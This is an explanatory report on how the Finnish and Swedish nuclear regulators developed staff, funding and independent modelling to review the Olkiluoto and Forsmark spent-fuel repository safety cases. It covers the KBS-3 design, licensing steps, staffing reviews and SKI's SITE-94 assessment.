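# How the Finnish and Swedish nuclear regulators built the capacity to review repository safety cases

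## The two regulators, the two developers and the safety cases under review

A geological repository for spent nuclear fuel is a network of tunnels, several hundred metres down in solid rock, where a country intends to leave its reactors' used fuel permanently. Finland and Sweden are among the countries furthest along in building one. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government granted an operating licence to the repository on the island of Olkiluoto, the first such licence in the world, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The Swedish government had licensed a repository of the same design at Forsmark in January 2022. Posiva in Finland and SKB in Sweden, each owned by its country's nuclear power producers, design the repositories and must prove them safe. The regulators, Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) and the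 Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), then judge the proof. SSM was formed in 2008 by merging the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) and the Radiation Protection Institute (SSI).

The Finnish repository has to keep spent fuel safe for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), and no experiment can cover that period. No country has yet run a repository for spent fuel, so there is no operating record to consult either. The evidence consists of laboratory work, measurements at the site and computer models, and the applicant produced most of it. When SKB applied for its licence in 2011, it had been developing its method for almost thirty years and had its own laboratories for rock, canisters and clay, according to SSM's Dverstorp in *Terms of Reference for an International Peer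 Review of SKB's Post-Closure Safety* (2011). His colleague Anderberg, in *Regulatory Challenges in the Licensing of a Spent Nuclear Fuel Repository* (2014), described SSM as a "small regulator", with about 15 people at the core of its review. Neither authority could treat the neighbouring country's application as an independent second opinion, because Posiva and SKB had worked on the design together for decades.

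### The KBS-3 design

Both repositories follow KBS-3, a design SKB presented in 1983. It relies first on containing the fuel in sealed metal canisters, which release nothing radioactive as long as they stay tight. The other barriers keep conditions around the canisters mild enough for them to last, and slow the spread of radioactive substances if a canister fails. STUK (2015) reviewed the functions Posiva assigns to each barrier as part of its assessment of Posiva's construction plans.

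The innermost component is the fuel, which is solid uranium oxide. It spends at least 20 years in interim storage before disposal (Posiva proposed 30 to 50), while its heat and radioactivity fall. Posiva assigned the fuel no safety function of its own, but STUK considered the oxide's slow dissolution in groundwater a key factor for safety if a canister leaks.

The canister has a cast iron insert for mechanical strength inside a copper shell that resists corrosion. It must also keep the fuel arranged so that no self-sustaining chain reaction can start. Each canister stands in a hole drilled from a tunnel, surrounded by a buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water. The buffer shields the canister from outside processes that could damage it, and would hold back radioactive substances if the canister failed.

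More swelling clay fills the tunnel, with a concrete plug at its end. This backfill helps keep the buffer and the nearby rock stable. When disposal ends, Posiva will fill the remaining tunnels and shafts with clay and crushed rock so that they do not become easy routes for water between the repository and the surface. The last barrier is the bedrock, which separates the fuel from people and from changes above ground. It also keeps groundwater chemistry and flow predictable and slows any radioactive material that escapes.

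Deeper rock at Olkiluoto has fewer fractures and less water moves through it, but the stresses in the rock and the salt in the groundwater become less favourable. As a compromise, Posiva chose a depth of 400 to 450 metres, while SKB plans about 500. Posiva's reasoning about depth also covered permafrost. In its models, frost reaches 60 to 240 metres after 10,000 dry, cold years. It would take 100,000 such years to reach 400 metres, which Posiva thought unlikely. Because climate models are uncertain over such long periods, Posiva also estimated how frost at repository depth would affect the engineered barriers.

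Finnish law requires the barriers to complement each other, so that a deficiency in one safety function does not endanger the whole. After closure the repository needs no monitoring or upkeep, which is a strength of the design but also means that the regulator has to be convinced beforehand that it is safe.

### What a safety case contains and what a reviewer must establish

A safety case is the developer's structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the repository will be safe. In this report, that mostly means safe after closure. The Finnish decree on nuclear waste disposal defines it as "documentation for demonstrating compliance with the long-term safety requirements". The decree requires the case to include a numerical analysis based on experimental studies. This analysis is the safety assessment. Other arguments must supplement it where calculation is not feasible or is too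 uncertain.

In its 2012 safety case, for example, Posiva set performance targets for the barriers and then constructed scenarios in which canisters might fail and release radioactive substances. In the base scenario, one or a few canisters have a manufacturing defect from the start and every other barrier works as planned. Variant scenarios add further deviations, and disturbance scenarios cover unlikely events, such as a rock movement that cuts through a canister. For each scenario, Posiva calculated how radionuclides (radioactive atoms) would leave the canister and travel through clay and rock to the surface. To estimate doses, it considered a small community living beside the repository and getting its water and food there.

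The results have to stay below limits, which in Finland take two forms, because estimates of human exposure lose their reliability as the period grows. For at least several thousand years the limit is a dose: the most exposed people must receive less than 0.1 millisievert a year. Posiva calculated doses for the first 10,000 years. For later periods STUK sets a maximum release for each radionuclide, and the applicant may average releases over 1,000 years at most. If $R_i$ is the release of radionuclide $i$ and $L_i$ its limit, the requirement is

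$$\sum_i \frac{R_i}{L_i} < 1,$$

so a repository that came close to several limits at once would fail, even if it exceeded none of them.

In the base and variant scenarios, Posiva's calculated releases were about 10,000 times below the limits. The margin is smaller in the disturbance scenarios. If the rock moved and broke a canister 200 years after closure, the most exposed people would receive about 3 millisieverts a year, thirty times the dose limit. The case still passes because the decree allows the applicant to weight unlikely events by their probability, which brings the expected dose below 0.1 millisievert. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely the rock is to move, and when, which a reviewer could not check by repeating the dose calculation alone.

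Swedish rules set a risk target for protecting human health. Dverstorp explained that the rules are mostly not prescriptive: SSM sets objectives and reporting duties, and SKB has to show how it will meet them.

In both countries, the reviewer has to establish that the safety case is complete. This is harder than checking its contents, because a process the developer overlooked does not show up in the results. Dverstorp drew up questions for an international team that was also to examine SKB's case, including "Is anything missing or amiss?" STUK accepted Posiva's scenarios for a construction licence, but could not tell from the documents whether Posiva had looked systematically for every important way the repository could evolve.

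The data and models also need to be trustworthy. Finnish rules require the applicant to validate them as far as possible and to match them to the conditions likely at the site. This leaves much to expert judgement when those conditions lie tens of thousands of years ahead. Each quantity needs to have the same value throughout the safety case. STUK found inconsistent data in documents that Posiva had compiled at different stages, and suggested "freezing" the data earlier next time.

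The calculations should err on the safe side, so that real exposures stay below the calculated ones with a high degree of certainty. The applicant must separately assess what remains uncertain and how much it matters. SKB could not excavate at Forsmark until it held a licence, so some questions about the rock had to stay open. According to Anderberg, SKB therefore has to "make probable" that the repository is feasible, with high confidence that it can meet the requirements, and SSM has to decide which uncertainties are critical to the government's decision and which can wait for a later stage.

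The regulator must ultimately decide whether the repository meets the requirements, and low calculated doses alone are not enough to show that it does. Most of Posiva's performance targets lacked a criterion, a property that could be measured or assessed to show that the barrier works. STUK therefore found it difficult to judge whether the targets were well founded.

### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

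Neither regulator grants the main licences. In Finland, Posiva, which is owned by the power companies TVO and Fortum, writes the application and the safety case. STUK reviews them and sends a statement and a safety assessment to the responsible ministry, and the government decides whether to grant the licence. The government cannot grant an operating licence without a positive opinion from STUK, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). STUK also issues the detailed safety requirements, the YVL Guides. It did not publish the guides it used for the construction review until 2013, after Posiva had applied, so Posiva had to prepare its application from drafts.

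An earlier step, the decision in principle, is essentially political (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen of STUK, *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application*, 2014). The government considers whether the project is in line with the overall good of society, the host municipality can veto it, and parliament chooses whether to ratify the government's decision.

SKB belongs to four Swedish nuclear power companies, with Vattenfall the largest shareholder, and has a statutory duty to dispose of the country's nuclear waste and to pay for it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had to apply to both SSM, under the Act on Nuclear Activities, and the Land and Environment Court, under the Environmental Code. SSM and the court each send a statement to the government, which then decides, and the municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn hold a veto. After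 the government grants a licence, SKB still needs SSM's approval before construction, trial operation and routine operation, as SSM's *A step-wise review* sets out.

| Step | Finland (Olkiluoto) | Sweden (Forsmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | Government, December 2000; parliament ratified it in May 2001 | No separate step |
| Application to build | 28 December 2012 | 16 March 2011 (also covers operation) |
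| Regulator's statement | February 2015 | 23 January 2018 |
| Government licence to build | November 2015 | 27 January 2022 (also covers operation) |
| Application to operate | 30 December 2021 | No separate application to the government |
| Regulator's statement on operation | 4 August 2026 | No separate statement to the government |
| Government licence to operate | 22 October 2026 | Included in the 2022 licence |
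| Approvals still ahead after the latest licence | STUK's inspection before start-up | SSM's approvals for construction, trial operation and routine operation |

Finland thus requires two government decisions where Sweden requires one, and Sweden leaves more of the later control to its regulator. In both countries the regulator reviews the safety case again at each stage. SKB submitted a preliminary safety analysis report in January 2025, according to SKB's *The review process*, and may not start building underground until SSM has approved it. The Finnish licence requires Posiva to send STUK an updated long-term safety case within ten years, and World Nuclear News reports that disposal is expected to end in the 2120s. A regulator overseeing such a project needs to maintain its expertise for generations rather than assemble a team for one application and then dissolve it.

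### The size of the two applications

SR-Site, SKB's safety case of 2011, supports the plan for 6,000 canisters holding 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel. Its main report runs to about 1,000 pages. Dverstorp listed 17 technical reports as its primary references, on subjects that include canister manufacture, the behaviour of the clay, future climates, future human actions and the movement of radionuclides. Two more reports, of about 100 pages each, justify SKB's choice of site and method. Reviewers can trace figures to their origin in a further layer of supporting technical reports.

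According to Heinonen and colleagues, Posiva's equivalent safety case, TURVA-2012, consists of a synthesis, ten main reports and several supporting reports. It was the largest part of what STUK received, but STUK also had to review a preliminary safety analysis report for the facility, a probabilistic risk assessment, and plans for quality management, security, emergencies and the control of nuclear material. The documents came in batches. Posiva kept updating them during STUK's review in 2013 and 2014, partly because its design was advancing and partly because STUK had asked for clarification.

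The regulators could not match the developers' programmes, but judging a safety case takes less work than producing one. The work is still substantial. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its external experts have put more than 250 person-years into the Finnish project since 2000. The two countries built the capacity for this work in five ways. The regulators kept a small staff of their own and had a way to fund it. They made or commissioned safety assessments and calculations independent of the developers. They followed the developers' work for decades before any application arrived. Public research programmes trained specialists in the subject. The regulators also contracted outside experts for the reviews, and SSM relied on them heavily because Sweden had no technical support organisation (a standing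 expert body that does research and reviews for a regulator).

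## Review staff and who pays for them

### The people on each review team

SSM's core group of about 15 worked within a larger team. Anderberg counted 40 to 50 employees from all parts of the authority and nearly 40 outside experts under contract, mostly researchers and consultants from abroad. Strömberg and Dverstorp report in *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (2014) that the contractors supplied almost half of SSM's total review capacity.

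If 45 employees supplied a little more than half of the review capacity and 40 contractors the rest, the average employee put in about as much time as the average contractor. The core group presumably did far more than the average employee, so most of the others must have contributed less than a typical contractor. SSM also had ten operating reactors to supervise.

STUK staffed its review of Posiva's construction application in a similar way. It assigned its own specialists in waste management and nuclear facilities, and signed agreements with VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and with several foreign experts. Heinonen and colleagues put the total for 2013 at 60 to 70 experts and about 13 person-years. For 65 people, that averages about ten weeks each, though the work was probably divided less evenly. If eight people had worked on the review full time, for example, the other 57 would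 have averaged less than five weeks each.

A specialist can check a model of clay erosion or the strength of a cast iron insert in five weeks, but can hardly learn in that time how the result affects the rest of a safety case. The few people who worked on the review all year had to work that out. To help, STUK wrote a review plan that tied its earlier observations about Posiva's work to the safety requirements. All the experts used the plan as guidance, and STUK intended to structure its final evaluation the same way.

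The total of more than 250 person-years that Xinhua reported for 2000 to August 2026 averages just under ten a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it covers supervision of the whole project as well as the licence assessments, so reviewing the safety case accounts for only part of it. The yearly effort seems to have been fairly steady. STUK's own staff spent 10.4 person-years on Posiva in 2020, when the company was building the repository and had not yet applied to operate it (STUK, *Regulatory oversight of nuclear safety in Finland*, 2021). The table compares this with the other oversight that STUK charged to nuclear operators that year.

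| Subject of oversight in 2020 | Person-years | Share of charged work |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, a reactor not yet in operation | 22.2 | 29% |
| Loviisa reactors | 17.3 | 23% |
| Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors | 16.2 | 21% |
| Posiva's repository and encapsulation plant | 10.4 | 14% |
| Fennovoima's planned reactor | 9.0 | 12% |
| FiR 1 research reactor | 0.7 | 1% |
| Total | 75.8 | 100% |

The working time of STUK's nuclear safety staff came to 148.3 person-years, almost twice the charged total. Regulation work and support functions, which include administration and training, took 44.7 person-years, and holidays and absences took another 23.3. At these proportions, a regulator that wants ten person-years of review from its own staff has to employ about twenty people.

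### The developers' resources

In 2020 STUK charged €19.6 million for 75.8 person-years of oversight, or about €260,000 per person-year, including overheads. At that rate, 250 person-years of oversight would cost about €65 million. The repository had cost about €1 billion since 2004, according to an estimate in Particle News' *Finland's Onkalo nears start as regulator prepares June decision*. On these rough figures, Posiva spent about €15 for every €1 spent on overseeing it.

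The true ratio could be quite different. The €1 billion comes from a news aggregator and leaves out research from the 1980s and 1990s. Much of it must have paid for excavation, buildings and machinery, so it is a poor guide to how many scientists Posiva employed. The €65 million applies 2020 costs to the whole period and assumes that contractors cost as much as employees. It is also slightly too high, because the €19.6 million includes radiation monitoring around the plants and the person-years do not. Comparing the number of scientists on each side would be more useful for planning a review, and that gap may well be narrower than the gap in money.

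In Sweden, SKB also had much more time than SSM. SKB had almost thirty years before it applied, while SSM took nearly seven years to review the application, about two more than it had planned in 2014.

### How the money reaches the regulator

In Finland, the companies that STUK supervises pay for most of its nuclear safety oversight. STUK bills them during the year, then sends a balancing bill after closing its accounts so that they pay exactly what the charged work cost. Nuclear safety oversight cost €21.6 million in 2020, and charged work made up 91 per cent of this. The state paid for the rest, which included international cooperation, emergency response and communications. STUK divides its overheads between charged and uncharged work according to the hours spent on each. These overheads include drafting regulations, developing staff competence and taking part in safety research, so Posiva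 and the reactor owners pay most of the cost of training the STUK staff who oversee them.

STUK bills Posiva for the work it does, so Posiva cannot limit a review by offering less money, and the government would save little by cutting one short. STUK did not expand between 2016 and 2020, though a regulator that can pass on its costs might be tempted to. Its nuclear safety staff worked 152.1 person-years in 2016 and 148.3 in 2020, and total costs fell slightly, from €22.1 million to €21.6 million.

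Billing the companies still leaves some economic pressure. STUK's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2020) reports that the countries in the international convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste reviewed Finland's arrangements in 2018. They listed "adequate resources and competence in tough economic situations" among its challenges, and named the government as well as the companies.

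In Sweden in the mid-1990s, the nuclear companies paid fees for supervision and research into the state budget. The government set the budgets of SKI and SSI and the objectives that the money was to serve. *Swedish Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1996), an international commission's report in the series Swedish Government Official Reports, describes the system. SKI received about SEK 61 million a year for regulatory work, of which about 10 million went to nuclear waste safety. That share, about a sixth, was close to Posiva's share of STUK's charged work in 2020.

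This route kept the companies from controlling the regulators' income, but it left the regulators exposed to general cuts in government spending. SKI's research budget fell by 13 per cent in 1995/96, and the government demanded cuts of about 4.5 per cent a year for 1997 and 1998. Together these cuts would have taken 9 per cent from SKI's regulatory budget and 21 per cent from its research budget. To avoid dismissals, SKI kept two professional posts vacant from the summer of 1995, one of them in nuclear waste management. It told the commission that it had been unable to finish evaluating the power companies' waste programme on time or to participate fully in local meetings about final disposal. SSI expected to lose one employee a year and warned that this would disrupt its supervision of the final disposal programme.

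The cuts can have saved the state little money, since fees covered the cost of both authorities. The commission pointed this out, and added that the power companies, which wanted competent and demanding regulators, seemed willing to pay. Industry funding did not protect the authorities from cuts, because the government controlled how much they could spend.

Sweden also has a Nuclear Waste Fund, into which the power companies pay for the disposal of their waste. The fund in effect paid for additional scrutiny from outside SSM, because its money allowed the host municipalities, regional authorities and certain environmental organisations to take part in the consultations before SKB applied. Several had followed the project for a long time and knew it well. Anderberg thought the arrangement had improved the licensing process.

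### The commission of 1996

In 1994 the Swedish government decided to have foreign experts examine its nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI. The eight-member commission included a retired director from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a section head from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safety specialists from Finland, France and Norway, and two people from a Scandinavian flight safety office. It concluded that SKI and SSI did their jobs adequately and that their staff were well qualified. About a fifth of the staff had postgraduate degrees.

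The commission worried about how few staff covered each subject. SKI had about 50 staff for reactors and waste together, which usually meant one specialist per field. Colleagues might know something about each other's subjects but could seldom take over at short notice. SSI had the same difficulty, especially in waste management. At SKI the heads of units were often also the leading experts, so other staff went to the same few people for both technical advice and decisions. The commission found that this created bottlenecks and made the organisation vulnerable if one of them left.

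It recommended more job rotation and training, and said managers should let junior staff do difficult work under supervision. But it acknowledged that these measures could not make most specialists interchangeable in the short term. SKI was too busy to carry out the training it had already planned.

Reactor safety problems made the shortage worse. SKI had to deal with them at once, so research, staff training and the drafting of general regulations fell behind. The commission's examples included clogged strainers, a problem that an incident at the Barsebäck plant had exposed, and the renovation of the oldest reactor at Oskarshamn. The owner had expected the renovation to take a year and a half, but it took about three years because new safety issues kept appearing. Repository work was also easy to postpone because construction was decades away, and the overdue evaluation of the waste programme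 suggests that this happened.

The commission attributed part of the problem to the lack of a technical support organisation. The company that became Studsvik had once filled this role in Sweden, but restructuring in the 1980s ended it. SKI therefore had no reserve for busy periods, nowhere to send a large review, and no partner outside the nuclear industry with which to train specialists. SKI replied that its research programme provided the support it needed. The commission disagreed, because a research programme cannot supply a workforce and because research was one of the first things to suffer when SKI was overloaded. It suggested making an agreement with a foreign support organisation or expanding the Nuclear Technology Centre at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

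The commission was more cautious about SKI's request for another SEK 9 million a year, enough for nine new employees. It thought SKI's resources were scarce for an authority without outside technical support, but it had not made a detailed analysis and could not say whether more staff would solve the problem or whether SKI was partly inefficient. Much of its evidence on workload came from the authorities, which had an interest in larger budgets. The vacant posts, the late evaluation and the finding that most fields had only one specialist are harder to dismiss.

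When SKB applied in 2011, SSM's nearly 40 contractors did much of the work that the commission had wanted a technical support organisation to do. The commission had also advised against merging SKI and SSI, proposing a standing joint group on nuclear waste instead. But the government merged them in 2008, which put the two small groups of waste specialists under one management. By 2014 SSM could assign 40 to 50 employees to a single review, most of them for only part of their time. SKI had had about that many employees for all its reactor and waste work in 1996.

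### The IAEA's reviews

The IAEA sends teams of international experts to countries that request a review. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the regulator and the rules it works under, while its ARTEMIS service examines how the country manages radioactive waste and spent fuel. EU law requires member states to invite such reviews at least every ten years. Sweden requested both in January 2018, according to SSM's *Kingdom of Sweden IRRS ARM Summary Report 2022* (2022).

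The IRRS team that visited Sweden in November 2022 found a comprehensive system of regulation. Among other improvements, it suggested making sure that SSM had enough qualified staff for all its statutory duties (IAEA, 2022). The team also recommended a national strategy for meeting the need for nuclear expertise, with the possible expansion of nuclear power in mind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA says Sweden is committed to a high level of safety*. It made sense to address that recommendation to the whole country, since SSM recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the companies it supervises.

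The ARTEMIS review followed in April 2023. SKB, the developer, welcomed the result and wrote that the experts had praised the disposal method, the choice of site and the dialogue with others involved. This is SKB's own account, and the review dealt mainly with the national waste system, so it does not settle the IRRS team's concern about staffing at SSM.

Finland received both an IRRS and an ARTEMIS mission in 2022. After the IRRS mission in October, the main improvement the IAEA (2022) highlighted was a faster revision of the nuclear legislation to cover every stage of a facility's life. According to the IAEA, the ARTEMIS team suggested that the government consider assessing the resources needed to govern the national waste programme, and consider "the need for redundancy in competence". Redundancy here means having more than one person who can do a given job, which SKI had lacked in most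 fields in 1996.

Liisa Heikinheimo, of the Finnish economy ministry, replied that the review supported the country's approach and offered valuable suggestions for the future. She called it especially important for Posiva's operating licence. Her statement did not commit the ministry to any extra posts.

The teams' concerns in 2022 were milder than the commission's in 1996. The teams did not tell Sweden or Finland that its regulator could not do its job, and a suggestion to "consider assessing" resources is very gentle advice. Still, after both countries had spent decades building up expertise in geological disposal, outsiders advised them to look at whether they had enough of it.

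### New reactors, late reviews and retirement

Reactor projects have continued to compete with repositories for reviewers. Safety analysts, inspectors, lawyers and managers can move to a reactor project, although a rock mechanics expert cannot easily do so. In 2012, while SSM was reviewing SKB's application, Vattenfall applied to replace one or two old reactors, and SSM also expected SKB to apply to extend the existing repository for short-lived waste. In Finland in 2020, Olkiluoto 3 and Fennovoima's project together took three times as many person-years as Posiva. World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees Finnish commitment to safe radwaste management* reports that the ARTEMIS team drew the Finnish government's attention to the future demands of its climate and energy strategy.

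The Finnish operating licence review ran about two and a half years late. STUK began it in May 2022, and the ministry first asked for an opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry then moved the deadline in stages to the end of June 2026, according to World Nuclear News. When the ministry set the June deadline, STUK called it possible but tight for both itself and Posiva. STUK delivered its statement in August 2026.

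A shortage of reviewers explains at most part of the delay. STUK could not finish until it had assessed and approved all of Posiva's material, and some of that was still outstanding when the ministry granted the last extension, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. Posiva described the delays as small and said that the process had gone fairly well. SSM had been in a similar position in 2014, when Anderberg warned that its timetable depended very much on how quickly SKB could supply the information SSM had asked for. A regulator waiting for an applicant's material has to keep its review team together for longer than planned, and cannot fully control for how long.

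Retirement is a slower problem, but these projects last so long that it is unavoidable. In 1996 the commission noted that SSI's staff seldom left and that their average age was high. Low turnover preserves knowledge of a project, but many experts may then retire at about the same time. A specialist who joined SKI at the age of 30 in 1983, when SKB presented KBS-3, would have turned 65 in 2018, the year SSM sent its statement on the repository to the government. In Finland, a reviewer who was 40 when STUK started on TURVA-2012 in 2013 will be 63 in 2036, the deadline for Posiva's first periodic safety assessment. Well before then, STUK will need younger people who know the subject, and they can learn it best while the earlier reviewers are still working.

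## Safety assessments and calculations made by the regulators themselves

In the 1990s SKI carried out two complete safety assessments of its own, years before it had an application to review. It published the first, Project-90, in 1991 and began the second, SITE-94, in August 1992. At the time it expected SKB to apply for permission to start building in the early 2000s, according to SKI's *Deep Repository Performance Assessment Project* (1997), the summary of SITE-94. SKI wanted to be able to judge that application with its own methods and staff.

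A complete assessment gives staff practice that they cannot get from reviewing single reports. By doing the whole chain of calculations, they learn how an assumption about fractures in the rock affects the corrosion of a canister, and then the dose to someone living above it. Project-90 had given SKI the basic methods and shown how strongly the results depend on the lifetime of the canisters, but SKI had never handled measurements from a real site. In SITE-94 it set out to learn how to use such measurements, to find a systematic way of building scenarios and keeping track of uncertainties, and to study what makes canisters fail. Eight people from its Office of Nuclear Waste formed the project group, and many Swedish and foreign consultants worked with them.

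### Real measurements from Äspö

SKI placed an imaginary KBS-3 repository under Äspö, an island on Sweden's south-east coast where SKB was building an underground laboratory. Nobody planned to dispose of fuel there, so SKI could practise without prejudging a real application. SKB let SKI use its measurements, including those from 14 deep boreholes. SKI left out everything SKB had learned underground, because SKB would have only surface mapping and borehole data when it chose a repository site.

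Interpreting these measurements took more effort than any other part of the project. Four groups worked in parallel on the structure of the rock, its groundwater, its chemistry and its mechanical behaviour, and then checked whether their models agreed. They wanted to start from raw data but found that SKB's database held mostly processed values. Some of these were estimates of how easily water flows through the rock, based on SKB's tests in sealed-off sections of borehole. When SKI had the same tests reinterpreted with a different mathematical model, the new estimates were several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

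SKI's geologists identified 52 fracture zones around the island and compared their three-dimensional map with two older ones, one by SKB and one by a former government board for spent fuel. The three maps agreed on the main structures but differed in detail, largely because each group extrapolated differently from the boreholes to the surrounding rock. SKI also tested its map against the places where water entered the boreholes. It found that 34 per cent of the inflows lay outside the zones of crushed rock on which the map relied, so a groundwater model built on the map alone would have missed many of the places where water flows.

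Based on the map, Äspö had room for about 380 canisters if they were placed right up to the edge of the surrounding fracture zones. Keeping them 10 metres away reduced this to 160, and the 100 metres SKB had suggested in its KBS-3 study ruled out Äspö altogether. SKI considered such distances somewhat arbitrary and wanted to base them on calculations of their effect on safety. SKB later kept a distance of 100 metres from the deformation zones at Forsmark.

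### Building the scenarios

SKI next set out to list everything that could affect the repository, collecting features, events and processes from all the international lists it could find. It drew them as a diagram, with 161 boxes and 668 lines showing which factor influenced which, and experts graded the importance of each line. A second diagram assigned every box and line to a group of specialists. This reduced the risk that each group would assume another was handling a process and leave it out of the analysis.

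In the Reference Case, SKI assumed that conditions outside the repository stayed as they are today. SKI knew this was unrealistic, but the assumption made it easier to see how much the results depended on the choice of models and data. The Central Scenario added a changing climate over 130,000 years, with ice sheets one to two kilometres thick that peaked about 60,000 and 110,000 years from now. SKI also described eight supplementary scenarios, including an earthquake, a nearby mine or well and a badly sealed shaft, but did not calculate their consequences.

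SKI estimated groundwater flow with two detailed models. The Discrete Feature model represented individual fractures, while the Stochastic Continuum model treated the rock as a continuous material whose ability to conduct water varied randomly from place to place. SKI could not tell from the data which was right, so it kept both. The models gave similar estimates of how well the rock would hold back radionuclides once SKI had allowed for the uncertainty in each. In the basic version of the Discrete Feature model, water flowed through fractures in only 33 per cent of the deposition holes. Travel times from the repository to the surface ranged from a few years to more than 10,000, depending on the canister's location.

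### From canister failure to dose

SKI modelled canister failure with a new computer code, CAMEO, which calculated how fast substances in the groundwater would reach the copper and corrode it. With the sulphide already present in the water and clay, the copper lasted about 10 million years or longer. The water also contained up to 1,000 times as much sulphate, which does not corrode copper in this way, but microbes can turn it into sulphide. If they did, the copper lasted only about 10,000 years.

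SKB was still developing the canister, and SKI thought that any estimate of how many would fail was too speculative. SKI therefore modelled a single canister and assumed that it failed after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. In another case, it assumed that the canister had a pinhole from the start.

A code called CALIBRE calculated how radionuclides would leave the fuel and move through the clay into the nearby rock, and another, CRYSTAL, modelled their movement along fractures towards the surface. SSI supplied a simple model of the surface environment. SKI then calculated the dose to people drinking from a well on the island, cautiously assuming that everything released ended up in the well. SKI ran 35 cases for the canister and its immediate surroundings and 29 that followed the releases to the well.

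Iodine-129 dominated the releases from the repository for the first 20,000 years of the basic case. Radium-226 dominated after that and caused the highest potential dose, at about 200,000 years. The peak from iodine-129 was 100 to 1,000 times higher if the clay buffer had cracked. Oxygen-rich water around the canister increased the release of technetium-99 by a factor of more than 10,000.

In most cases, many canisters would have had to fail within 100,000 years for doses to approach the regulatory limits. But if the buffer had also deteriorated and the water had a fast route to the surface, SKI thought only one or two failures would be acceptable. It did not consider the doses reliable enough to judge safety by, but reviewers learned from them where a developer's error would matter most.

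### What SITE-94 left behind, and what it cost

SKI finished the project with tested codes, its diagrams and a list of recommendations to SKB on how to record site data so that others could use them. The staff and consultants who had worked on it were probably more valuable in the long run. Björn Dverstorp, who managed SITE-94 from 1995, signed the preface for SKI when SKI and SSI (2001) reviewed SR 97, SKB's next major safety assessment, and he was still working on the SR-Site review in 2014. Joel Geier, a consultant who built the Discrete Feature model, later reviewed SKB's work at Forsmark for SSM. However, two of the eight members of the project group had moved to consulting firms by the time the summary appeared.

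SKI also asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) to arrange an outside review of its work. The NEA assembled a team, which studied the documents for several months and met SKI in Stockholm. According to OECD/NEA's *The SKI SITE-94 Project* (1997), the team's members came from American and French institutes that supported regulators, a British consultancy, the NEA, and two organisations that were developing repositories, Nirex in Britain and Atomic Energy of Canada. SKI thus went through the kind of review it would later give SKB. The team wrote its 33-page report for SKI's staff.

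SKI listed many shortcomings in its own work. It had given little attention to gas, microbes and the long-term behaviour of the clay, although its canister calculations suggested that microbes could shorten the copper's life a thousandfold. It had carried only some of the effects of climate change through to the dose calculations, because its codes could not handle conditions that varied over time. It also said that parts of the method needed more testing before it could use them in a real review.

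SITE-94 occupied SKI's small group of waste specialists for four years. It trained them to review a future application, but it probably also contributed to the delay in evaluating the power companies' waste programme. SKB did not apply until 2011, so SKI could have spread the work over more years, but it could not have known that in 1992.

A regulator may also grow attached to its own model and treat a developer's different approach as an error. SKI gave some grounds for this worry, because it believed that its diagram contained all the relevant factors and would need only moderate revision, and it planned to structure its reviews of SKB's work around the diagram. But it also used competing groundwater models and suggested that other experts grade the diagram. Practising on a site that SKB would never propose reduced the risk too, because SKI had no earlier conclusion about Forsmark to defend.

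### Reproducing SKB's calculations

SSM had a finished safety case to test when it reviewed SR-Site, and its modelling became narrower. Strömberg and Dverstorp describe two rounds of modelling, in which SSM's staff and consultants first tried to reproduce SKB's calculations of releases and doses, then explored how much safety depended on particular barriers and on the assumptions in SKB's models.

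In *Independent radionuclide transport modelling*, Pensado and Mohanty (2012) reported one of the first attempts. They worked at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, which had also supplied a member of the NEA team in 1997. They took all their data from two SKB reports and built a simpler model in the commercial program GoldSim, with 19 radionuclides instead of SKB's 37. The model covered the two kinds of canister failure that contributed to SKB's calculated risk. In one, sulphide corrodes the copper. In the other, an earthquake makes a fracture slip across a deposition hole and breaks the canister.

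Their results compared well with SKB's, and they concluded that an experienced modeller could reproduce the calculations from the published reports. But to match SKB's results they had to change some inputs, including the solubility of uranium and radium and the starting amount of selenium-79. Agreement after such changes is weaker evidence that SKB's results are right, but the changes showed SSM where SKB's reports might not match the data SKB had used.

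Pensado and Mohanty could not reproduce a decline in the releases of thorium-230 and radium-226 after an earthquake, and suggested asking SKB to explain the decline. They also noticed that SKB had left out radon gas escaping from the fuel. Radon decays within days and ends up as radioactive lead. Other consultants made two more sets of calculations to test particular claims by SKB. SSM's *Review of SKB's radionuclide transport methodology* (2012) lists gaps in the cases SKB had considered, problems with quality assurance and doubts about SKB's gas calculations.

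The second round included five extreme cases. SKB had constructed them to show what each barrier contributes and did not present any of them as a plausible future. In the first, the deposition holes have too little clay. In the second, every canister has a pinhole, and in the third, every canister has a large opening. The fourth combines missing clay with large openings. The fifth has large openings and fuel that dissolves within 100 years.

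Penfold (2014), in *Further Reproduction of SKB's Calculation Cases and Independent Calculations*, rebuilt all five in AMBER, a program for modelling how contaminants spread. Most results came within a factor of two to five of SKB's at the time of peak release. That is close for quantities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, but AMBER usually gave significantly higher releases from the rock. Penfold suspected that radionuclides in his model were moving too slowly into the pores of the rock, where they would be held back, but SKB had not published the intermediate results he needed to check this.

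The work confirmed that the canister was the most important engineered barrier and that the slow dissolution of the fuel also limited releases. Once a canister had failed, the rock did little to delay most radionuclides, except those that stick to mineral surfaces. Penfold had intended to add cases of his own, but SKB's were already so extreme that he found no useful alternatives. *Reproduction of SKB's Canister Failure Calculations* (Mohanty and Pensado, 2014) covers the same kind of case, so SSM had results from two teams using different software.

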